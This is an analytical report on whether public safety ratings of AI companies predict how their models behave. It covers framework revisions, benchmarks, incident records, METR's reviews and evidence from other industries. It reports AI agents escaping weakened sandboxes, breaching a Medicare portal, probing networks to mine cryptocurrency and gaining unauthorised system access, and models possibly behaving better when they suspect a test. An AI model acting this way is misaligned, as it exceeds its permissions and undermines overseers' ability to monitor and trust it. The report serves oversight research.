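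A before-and-after comparison also requires knowing when a company's commitments changed, and companies often don't make that clear. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive safety framework versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who must act, how firm the obligation is or what triggers it. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change and its direction.

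A reader relying on company announcements could not identify 64% of material changes. This includes changes that were only partly announced, such as when a company said it had updated its testing commitments but not whether it had tightened or loosened them. Excluding these, the figure is 30%. Companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. In nine cases, a company changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label, so two raters could download different documents with the same name.

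The coding is limited because a model from the Claude family did the first pass and no second person coded the commitments independently. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 and reclassified many from silent to partially announced, which lowers the 30% figure but does not change the 64% figure. The model's repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material, but less closely on which ones companies had announced.

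Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Meanwhile, FLI's grades for safety frameworks mostly rose. Anthropic went from a D+ in 2024 to a B- in 2026, OpenAI from a D- to a C+, and Meta from an F to a C-. A rising grade doesn't mean that a company has kept its earlier promises, because a framework can lose several promises and still improve if it gains better ones, and reviewers may give credit for added detail.

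### The withdrawn pause commitment

Anthropic's best-known promise was not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy under which it would consider a pause depending on what its competitors did. A Future of Life Institute reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments.

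GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six companies, including Anthropic, whose frameworks consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. By that reasoning, a company that stops while others continue prevents little harm. The objection is that every company can reason this way, so none of them stops.

The reviewers may have been especially likely to object. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Even so, the grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers valued the framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside review.

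Anthropic's models still improved on at least one test under the new policy. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had weakened so they could get out. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

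Anthropic dropped a safety promise that reviewers cared about and then released a much better-behaved model, but this is little evidence against the ratings. Both models came out after Anthropic had withdrawn the promise, so they don't provide a before-and-after comparison. FLI's overall score for Anthropic also didn't fall enough to predict worse behaviour.

A pause commitment also has little to do with whether a model stays inside a sandbox. It matters when a company finds a model too dangerous to continue with, which may happen rarely or never.

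The pause is also a small part of SaferAI's scoring, where the criterion on putting development on hold makes up about 3% of the total. Anthropic got 50% on that criterion in June 2025, so a score of zero would have lowered its total by 1.6 points out of 100. Meta scored highest on the criterion, at 90%, though its total was much lower than Anthropic's.

Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% also calls for caution. Opus 5.5, another Claude model, had a rate of 3.3%, so Mythos 5 may have been unusually bad rather than a normal starting point. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. If, as an extreme case, it recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, its rate in the scenarios it took to be real would be 31%.

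A company that gave up a practice that affects its models more directly, such as outside testing before release, would provide a better test of the ratings. If its next few models were just as safe, that would be evidence that the practice had mattered little.

### Experiments on training

A company's new model may differ from its previous one in training data, size, safeguards and post-training all at once. An experiment can instead start from one model, change only part of its training and compare the results, which keeps the model's capability and the company's nationality and culture the same.

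In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

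Training the model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. Its score on that test improved, but its results in separate audits of its behaviour did not. The model had apparently learned how to behave in one kind of situation without becoming safer in general.

This is good evidence that training causes safer behaviour, and it also shows why a company's rising benchmark scores can mislead. The refusal rate of xAI's model nearly doubled in about half a year, while its resistance to attacks on agents got worse. Narrow training on refusals could produce that pattern, but so could many other things, and xAI's published results aren't enough to identify the cause.

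The study is limited because Anthropic ran it on its own older models, and because a rate near zero on one set of fictional dilemmas doesn't imply a rate near zero elsewhere. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing what often happens, so this is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over to new situations.

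The ratings hardly reflect the difference between good and bad training methods. Two companies could publish equally detailed descriptions of how their models should behave and get the same credit from FLI. One might train its model on the reasons behind those rules, and the other only on examples that resemble popular benchmarks. Going by this study, the first company's model would probably behave better in situations that neither company had planned for.

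### Which practices can reach the model

Some of the 28 indicators behind the practice score can affect what a model does by leading the company to train it differently, and others by improving the safeguards around it, such as filters and monitoring. Most would need several further steps to do either.

| What the practice can change | FLI indicators |
|---|---|
| The model itself (4) | Dangerous-capability tests; outside testing before release; technical safety research; a published description of intended behaviour |
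| Safeguards around the model (3) | Bug bounties; internal monitoring and control; the framework's measures for treating risks |
| Neither directly (21) | Three on the quality of testing; the other three parts of the safety framework; existential safety strategy; support for outside researchers; company structure; three on whistleblowing; nine on disclosure, pledges and public policy |

If every indicator counted equally within its domain, the first group would make up about 14% of the practice score and the second about 13%. The remaining 73% would come from practices that don't directly affect how models behave. FLI's reviewers choose their own weights, so the true shares are unknown. The grouping is also debatable, because someone could argue that better tests lead directly to better models. The three indicators on the quality of testing cover methods for drawing out a model's full abilities,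 trials of whether it helps people do harm, and independent review. Moving them into the first group would raise the combined share of the first two groups from 27% to 37%.

Even the practices in the first group only give a company the chance to change its model. A test doesn't alter a model unless the company acts on the result, and the timing matters too. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. Their findings could still improve the version customers got, but they came too late for the version employees had already been using.

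The published description of intended behaviour is in the first group because training on documents about the constitution helped in experiments such as the one by Kutasov and colleagues. FLI grades whether a company publishes such a document and how detailed it is. A company could therefore get credit for a description it never uses in training, or no credit for an excellent one that it trains on but keeps private.

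Whistleblower protection can affect a model's behavior only indirectly, through a series of steps. An employee has to notice that the company has skipped a test, and trust the policy enough to report it. Managers then have to order the test, the test has to find a fault, and engineers have to fix it. If each of these five steps happened half the time, the policy would change a model in about one case in 32. The policy could still be well worth having, because one of those rare cases might be very serious, but its effect probably wouldn't show up in average benchmark scores.

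Practices that don't directly affect how a model behaves are often the easiest to adopt. In July 2025 FLI listed ways for companies to raise their scores on its index "with relatively modest effort", and it advised Anthropic, among others, to publish its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had done so by the 2026 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies. If companies respond to it by adopting the easiest practices first, their ratings will rise faster than their models' behavior improves.

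### Crediting one practice or the whole bundle

Companies that do well in one of FLI's domains usually do well in the others. Across the nine companies in the 2026 edition, for example, grades for Risk Assessment and for Governance & Accountability have a rank correlation of 0.87. Because good practices tend to occur together, any one of them can appear to predict safe behaviour even if it doesn't contribute to that behaviour.

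Across the seven companies tested, Agent Red Teaming results have a correlation of 0.87 with the grade for Governance & Accountability, which covers company structure and whistleblowing, and 0.85 with the grade for Risk Assessment, which covers testing. This is a serious problem for the idea that testing explains the link between practice scores and resistance to attack. The first correlation doesn't show that a whistleblowing policy stops jailbreaks, and the second gives no more reason to credit testing, so the case for testing rests on how it works.

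Tracking a single practice, such as bug bounties, over time provides a little evidence. Google's bug bounty programme excluded jailbreaks in mid-2025 and now offers its highest rewards for reports of rogue actions. In Agent Red Teaming, attacks on Google's flagship model succeeded 91% of the time in late 2025 and 68% in 2026. Anthropic raised its top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, but the success rate against its flagship rose from 40% to 44.5%. Z.ai has no known bug bounty programme, yet the success rate against its model fell from 83% to 76%. These cases are too few to show whether bug bounties are very useful or make no difference.

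Adjusting statistically for the other practices won't isolate each practice's effect either. There are 28 indicators and at most eight companies with benchmark results, so many different sets of weights would fit the results equally well. For example, the differences between companies could be attributed entirely to outside testing or entirely to company structure.

This matters more to a regulator than to a buyer, because a law usually requires only one or two practices. Requiring every developer to have a whistleblower policy would raise the lowest ratings, but it wouldn't give those developers the safety teams, testing budgets and training methods that the best-rated companies also have.

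Companies could supply better evidence. After an outside tester or bounty hunter reported a fault, a company could publish how often the model failed before and after the fix, and whether it also improved on similar problems that the fix hadn't targeted. The change in failure rate would connect an improvement to one practice, and the results on similar problems would reveal the kind of narrow training that Kutasov and colleagues found.

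## What incidents and reviews with inside access add

The companies with the best safety ratings have some of the longest public records of serious incidents. A company's record also grows with its number of users, what its products can do and how openly it reports, so this pattern doesn't show that good practices cause harm. Reviewers who see a company's internal evidence can avoid some of the problems with comparing public records. In one such review, in October 2026, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk, but attributed little of that to the company's safety practices.

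### The incident record

The Future of Life Institute lists serious incidents at all nine companies in its Summer 2026 report. The list is part of the evidence for the Current Harms domain, so the practice score does not include it.

Some entries have little to do with how a model behaves. DeepSeek left a database of over a million records, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. Hackers stole source code from Mistral. A Chinese government centre said Z.ai had collected more data than its users had authorised.

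Excluding these security and privacy failures, OpenAI has five entries and Anthropic has two. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba have one each, not counting a lawsuit against Google over a chatbot built by another company, Character.AI. The three companies with the lowest practice scores have none. The rank correlation between practice scores and the number of entries is 0.93, so at face value the better-rated companies do more harm. This correlation is as strong as the one between practice scores and resistance to attack, which shows better-rated companies' models resisting attacks better.

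The entries differ, though. One of Anthropic's two concerns a spying campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. Anthropic detected the campaign itself and published a report on it. The other is based on press reports that Claude may have helped select targets before a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied those reports.

### Four cases

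Four cases from companies with different grades show how much the strength of the evidence varies.

| Case | Company's FLI grade | Established or admitted | Alleged or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images made with Grok | xAI, F | Grok made them in large numbers, and xAI later restricted it | Whether Grok made abuse images from three teenagers' photos |
| Deaths of ChatGPT users | OpenAI, C | Families have sued over the deaths | Whether ChatGPT contributed, and whether OpenAI knowingly removed safeguards |
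| Agent that mined cryptocurrency | Alibaba, D- | Its developers described what it did | Little |
| Breach of a Medicare portal | OpenAI, C | An agent got in without permission, and OpenAI reported it late | Whether anyone committed an offence |

In January 2026, Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on the social network X over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made 3 million such images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. xAI first blamed users. Eleven days later it said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, but investigators found that the separate Grok app could still do it.

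xAI's F makes this look like a success for the ratings, but the F came afterwards. In the December 2025 edition, weeks before the images spread, xAI had a D and ranked fourth of eight companies, just above Z.ai and Meta. A reader of that edition would have had little reason to expect xAI to have the next big failure.

The ChatGPT lawsuits are much harder to assess. One couple alleges that the chatbot told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with a sedative, and that he died of the resulting overdose. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version involved. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. They cite OpenAI's policy documents as evidence that the company deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before he died. FLI lists no ruling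 in either case.

Another OpenAI case is more clearly connected to the company's practices. An 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI first said the account hadn't met its threshold for a credible threat, then apologised and made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. If the report about the employees is right, OpenAI's monitoring worked but its managers made the wrong decision. A rating based on published policies would probably miss such a failure.

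Alibaba's case involved no user. During a training run, its ROME agent began probing internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The alert came from a firewall rather than the research team, and the public knows about the incident because Alibaba's researchers described it in a paper. Without that disclosure, Alibaba would have had no entry for model behaviour.

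Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. In the Australian case, OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent tried different techniques to get the information and ended up with access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. By late September, the government had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

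OpenAI told the Australian government about the June 18 breach 84 days after it happened, by email to a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it discovered the breach in mid-August, waited to report it so that it could give a full account, and now regards the delay as a mistake.

This is a fairer test of the ratings than the Grok case, because FLI stopped collecting evidence on June 3, fifteen days before the breach. OpenAI had the second-best practice score and a B- for Information Sharing, the domain that covers telling governments about serious incidents. It then took roughly four weeks to report a breach it knew about. One late report can't refute a grade, but the grade is supposed to predict how promptly a company reports incidents like this.

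### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents the public hears about is roughly

users × incidents per user × share of incidents that become public.

Only the middle term measures safety. Suppose company A has 500 million users and publishes most of its incidents, while company B has 20 million users and publishes very few of its own.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million | 20 million |
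| Incidents per 10 million users | 2 | 5 |
| All incidents | 100 | 10 |
| Share that become public | 60% | 10% |
| Public incidents | 60 | 1 |
| Public incidents per 10 million users | 1.2 | 0.5 |

A has 60 times as many public incidents as B. Dividing by the number of users reduces the ratio to 2.4, which still makes A look worse, even though B's products cause incidents two and a half times as often. Outsiders can't fully correct the comparison because they don't know what share of each developer's incidents becomes public. If A made every incident public, its count would rise from 60 to 100 without any additional harm.

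The number of users can also be the wrong denominator for incident rates. OpenAI's own staff were running the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and Alibaba's agent was still in training. For agents, a better denominator would be the number of tasks they perform with internet access, because a chatbot that can only answer questions can't break into a portal, however badly its developer trained it. Companies seldom publish that number.

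Open weights add another bias. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral can't monitor most use of their leading models, so they may have no entries only because nobody traced an incident to them.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches, as Anthropic's recent experience shows. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. The first search had missed the batch of transcripts containing this case. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

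Even within one company, the rate depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the four incidents were among them. In the British cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, the testers deliberately connected the model to the internet, and its unauthorised actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers.

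Companies also influence how outsiders classify an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the test incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But in an earlier letter to Congress, Anthropic had called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company later retreated from that wording. A rater who relied on the letter would have blamed the test setup and not the model.

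Luck matters most for the worst incidents, because there are so few of them. Hundreds of OpenAI agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had nothing as severe.

Incidents are therefore poor evidence for ranking companies, but they can show that a particular practice failed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't notice its own agent's intrusion for about two months. No benchmark in FLI's tables would have shown this.

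### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend, is based on eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong capabilities for acting covertly. Others are about the models' alignment and about safeguards that would limit the damage if alignment failed.

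In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

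This weakens any inference from a clean record to good practice. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one and inclined to, and safeguards that fail to stop it. If these are independent, then

chance of catastrophe = chance it is able × chance it is inclined × chance safeguards fail.

Suppose the last two chances are 10% each at a careful company and 50% each at a careless one. If both companies' models are certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the careful company has a 99% chance of avoiding one and the careless company a 75% chance, so a clean record is some evidence of care. But if each model has only a one in a thousand chance of being able to cause one, those figures become 99.999% and 99.975%, and a clean record is almost no evidence of care.

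The practices may still be good. METR's finding means that they haven't yet been the main thing keeping the risk low, and that the risk could rise with the next model even if Anthropic changes nothing else. Anthropic already raised its own estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes.

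Having more capable models therefore raises the catastrophic risk from the better-rated companies, although more capable models scored as safer on most of FLI's benchmarks. A company with a C+ for its practices might pose more catastrophic risk than a company with an F whose models are too weak to do much harm. This argument applies much less to ordinary failures such as lying or helping with fraud, because current models are already capable of them.

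Inside evidence also showed that public information can make a company's safeguards look stronger than they are. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The report also disclosed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. FLI's reviewers finished collecting evidence more than two months before that disclosure, so their grades for Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reflect it.

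### How far to trust an inside review

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help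 competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe some of what was redacted.

Critics also doubt METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a research centre with some AI companies' employees. Benton was about to join METR when he described leaving Anthropic's safety team. These are good reasons to want stronger safeguards, but METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes.

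Inside reviews can't yet test the ratings, because the badly rated companies haven't had comparable reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies with the highest practice scores. If companies with more to hide are less likely to take part, reviews of the missing companies would probably be the least favorable.

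### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* making such reviews regular and more rigorous. Auditors would check the safety and security claims of the companies with the most advanced models and judge their practices against relevant standards. They would have secure access to confidential information, including training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

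The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential material, depend less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, but at Level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

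Audits of this kind would fill several gaps in ratings that depend, as SaferAI's do, on what companies publish.

| What a public rating can miss | What auditors would do | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| A company not applying its own safeguards | Compare its claims with its systems and records | Anthropic's filters for biological weapons |
| Risks from models used only inside a company | Examine internal use as well as products | The agents at Alibaba and OpenAI |
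| Unfavourable evidence that a company withholds | Read the confidential evidence | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Changes after the evidence cut-off | Monitor continuously and review after major releases or incidents | The Medicare breach |

Auditors with access to usage logs could also count how many tasks a company's agents perform and search a random sample for unreported incidents. The results would supply the missing terms in the formula above. The access that Brundage and colleagues describe should make this calculation possible, though they don't propose it.

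An auditor paid by its client has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, alternative ways of paying, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and SaferAI, and might gain business from the plan. Still, two SaferAI employees co-wrote a paper arguing that public information isn't enough.

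Audits would be most useful for judging the ratings if they covered some companies with good grades and some with bad ones. Researchers could then see whether FLI's and SaferAI's cheaper assessments rank companies in the same order as auditors who have seen confidential evidence. Voluntary audits are unlikely to cover that range, but audits required by law might. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

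## Whether practice ratings predict outcomes in other industries

Only about ten AI companies have safety ratings, but thousands of hospitals, factories and large corporations have had ratings or certificates for years. Researchers have compared these ratings and certificates with deaths, injuries and pollution. Well-rated organisations are often safer, but the differences are usually modest, and some existed before the organisation earned its certificate. SaferAI takes its criteria from other industries, but mainly from aviation, nuclear power and finance, which these studies don't cover.

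### Selection and treatment

Organisations with a safety certificate can have fewer accidents for two reasons. Safer organisations may be more likely to seek one, which researchers call selection. The work of earning and keeping it may also make an organisation safer, which they call treatment. Selection is enough to make a certificate useful to a buyer, but a regulator who requires it will make organisations safer only if there is a treatment effect.

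The best evidence concerns OHSAS 18001, an international standard for health and safety at work. The standard requires a workplace to have certain procedures, so a certificate is not a direct measure of injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury figures for US workplaces. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces.

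To isolate the treatment effect, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose certified workplaces go from 10 injuries a year to 7, while the others go from 12 to 10.5. The certified group ends up with a third fewer injuries, but it began with a sixth fewer. The effect of certification is the change in the ratio between the groups,

(7 / 10.5) / (10 / 12) = 0.80,

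or 20% fewer injuries. Those numbers are invented, but 20% is also what Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for injury and illness cases. The method can still mislead if, for example, a new manager both applies for the certificate and replaces the dangerous machines.

A Danish study found that safer workplaces were more likely to adopt a certified safety system, but that certification had no clear effect on their safety. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted such a system with 12,297 similar ones that didn't. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after.

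If certification had cut severe accidents by 20% in Denmark, the adopters' risk would have ended up about 31% lower than the others'. The 95% interval for the difference measured later runs from 3% to 25% lower, so the study probably didn't miss an effect that large by chance. However, some adopters may have started improving more than two years before certification to qualify. In that case, part of the difference that looks like selection is an effect of preparing for certification.

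Certified workplaces were safer in both studies, but their conclusions about why differ. The comparisons of AI companies have the same weakness, because a correlation between grades and benchmark scores would fit either explanation. Companies don't apply for an FLI grade, but they choose whether to publish a framework and answer the survey, and careful companies may be more willing to do both.

### Hospital accreditation

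A US hospital's accreditation is a weak predictor of whether its patients survive. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 hospitals accredited by independent organisations with 1,063 reviewed by state agencies instead. The study used 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over, and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

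| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' experience, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only medical readmissions and star ratings differed significantly, and patients rated the state-reviewed hospitals higher. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which was above the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were making four main comparisons. If the difference is real, it amounts to four deaths per thousand admissions, which is not trivial.

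State agencies inspected the other hospitals in the study too, so it shows that paying a private accreditor adds little to a government review, not that inspection is useless. The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals that used two different accreditors and found a significant difference in only 1 of 24 outcomes, about what chance would produce.

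The link may be weak partly because surveyors, according to Lam and colleagues, focus more on a hospital's structure and procedures than on whether its patients do well. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018) notes that accredited hospitals have done better on measures of the quality of care, many of which the largest accreditor emphasises. Whether a patient dies also depends on much else, including how ill they were on arrival.

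Other research is more favourable to accreditation. The literature review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counts 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and 5 that did not. This count is a crude measure because journals may be more likely to publish positive results. But some of these studies compared hospitals by how fully they met the standards and found lower mortality at those with high compliance. About three-quarters of US hospitals are accredited, so accreditation alone can't distinguish good hospitals from very good ones. FLI's and SaferAI's graded scores could distinguish more finely between AI developers.

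### Random inspections

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had no inspection. Injury rates fell 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell 26%. Because the inspections were assigned at random, selection can't explain these results.

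The study wasn't quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which the state had drawn its random sample and had to pick the comparison group themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates its causal evidence as moderate.

The same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later studied a federal programme that chose some of its inspections by lottery. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

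The researchers' prespecified analysis gave a smaller effect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so the effect of an inspection was about 4%. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because 24% of the workplaces not chosen were also inspected within the following three years, which narrows the difference between the groups.

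Inspections probably reduce injuries, though perhaps by only a few percent. An inspector visits the workplace and can enforce the law, while FLI's reviewers read documents and can impose no penalty beyond a low grade. So these results support the proposed audits of AI companies more than they support the existing ratings.

### When policy and daily work separate

An organisation can have excellent written procedures that its staff ignore. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep them separate from how people actually work, which is called decoupling. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if a company writes a careful safety framework because customers ask for one, but the engineers who train its models never read it.

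Decoupling, where a workplace has safety procedures but does little prevention, seems to be uncommon among certified workplaces. In *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces about their safety procedures and specific preventive work. Certified workplaces scored higher on both, but a small group of them reported many procedures and little prevention, and another small group made considerably less effort than uncertified workplaces. The workplaces reported on their own practices, so the survey may understate the problem.

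Ratings of documents can't detect decoupling, which has already happened at AI companies. For example, Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't run on contractors' conversations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on industrial disasters to warn AI developers about decoupling. It describes organisations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk.

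Kroll and colleagues also criticise reliance on benchmarks. They argue that a benchmark tests only the model, while accidents come from the way components, people and incentives interact, and can happen even when every component works as specified. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem new to its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military aircraft. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, pilots weren't told, and fatal crashes followed. A company's practices might similarly prevent accidents that no test of its model would reveal. An injury count reflects the whole workplace, so it is a better outcome measure than most of those available for AI.

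### Corporate sustainability ratings

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are perhaps the most similar to FLI's grades, since in both, outsiders score whole companies on many topics. *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2008) tested the environmental ratings that one agency, KLD, gave 588 large US companies. KLD recorded up to seven "strengths", such as recycling and pollution prevention, and up to seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions and regulatory problems.

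The number of concerns in a company's rating predicted later harm, but the total number of strengths didn't. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, one more concern was associated with nearly three times the toxic emissions and 69% higher penalties. Much of this was because companies with poor records continued to do poorly. Adjusting for each company's earlier record reduced the differences to 33% for emissions and 50% for penalties, so the ratings still added some information beyond that record.

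Most of FLI's practice indicators resemble KLD's strengths, because they credit a company for what it has set up. Past incidents and benchmark results, which the practice score excludes, are closer to KLD's concerns. Excluding them makes the test fairer, but it may also remove the most predictive part of the grade, and a school choosing a chatbot has no reason to ignore a company's record.

ESG ratings also depend heavily on which agency issues them. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in how the agencies measured the same topic accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which topics they covered for 38%, and differences in how they weighted the topics for 6%. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation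 of 0.99, partly because credit agencies all try to predict the same event, a failure to repay.

FLI and SaferAI agree more closely (0.9), but on only five companies and with shared evidence.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly on one topic tended to score it highly on others. The effect accounted for 15% of the variation in topic scores, after adjusting for the company and the topic. A halo effect could help explain why companies that do well in one of FLI's domains usually do well in the others, because reviewers who admire a company may grade it generously in every domain they review. FLI's reviewers grade only the domains near their own fields, which should limit the effect.

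Ratings seem to predict better when raters agree. Serafeim and Yoon (2022) found in *Stock price reactions to ESG news* that a company's average ESG rating predicted how positive later news about it would be, but less well when the raters disagreed. News coverage is only a rough measure of conduct, since a good reputation may attract kinder coverage. Still, the result is a reason to trust the AI ratings more for Anthropic, which ranks first in several of them, than for Google DeepMind or Meta, on which they differ.

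### Which conditions the AI ratings meet

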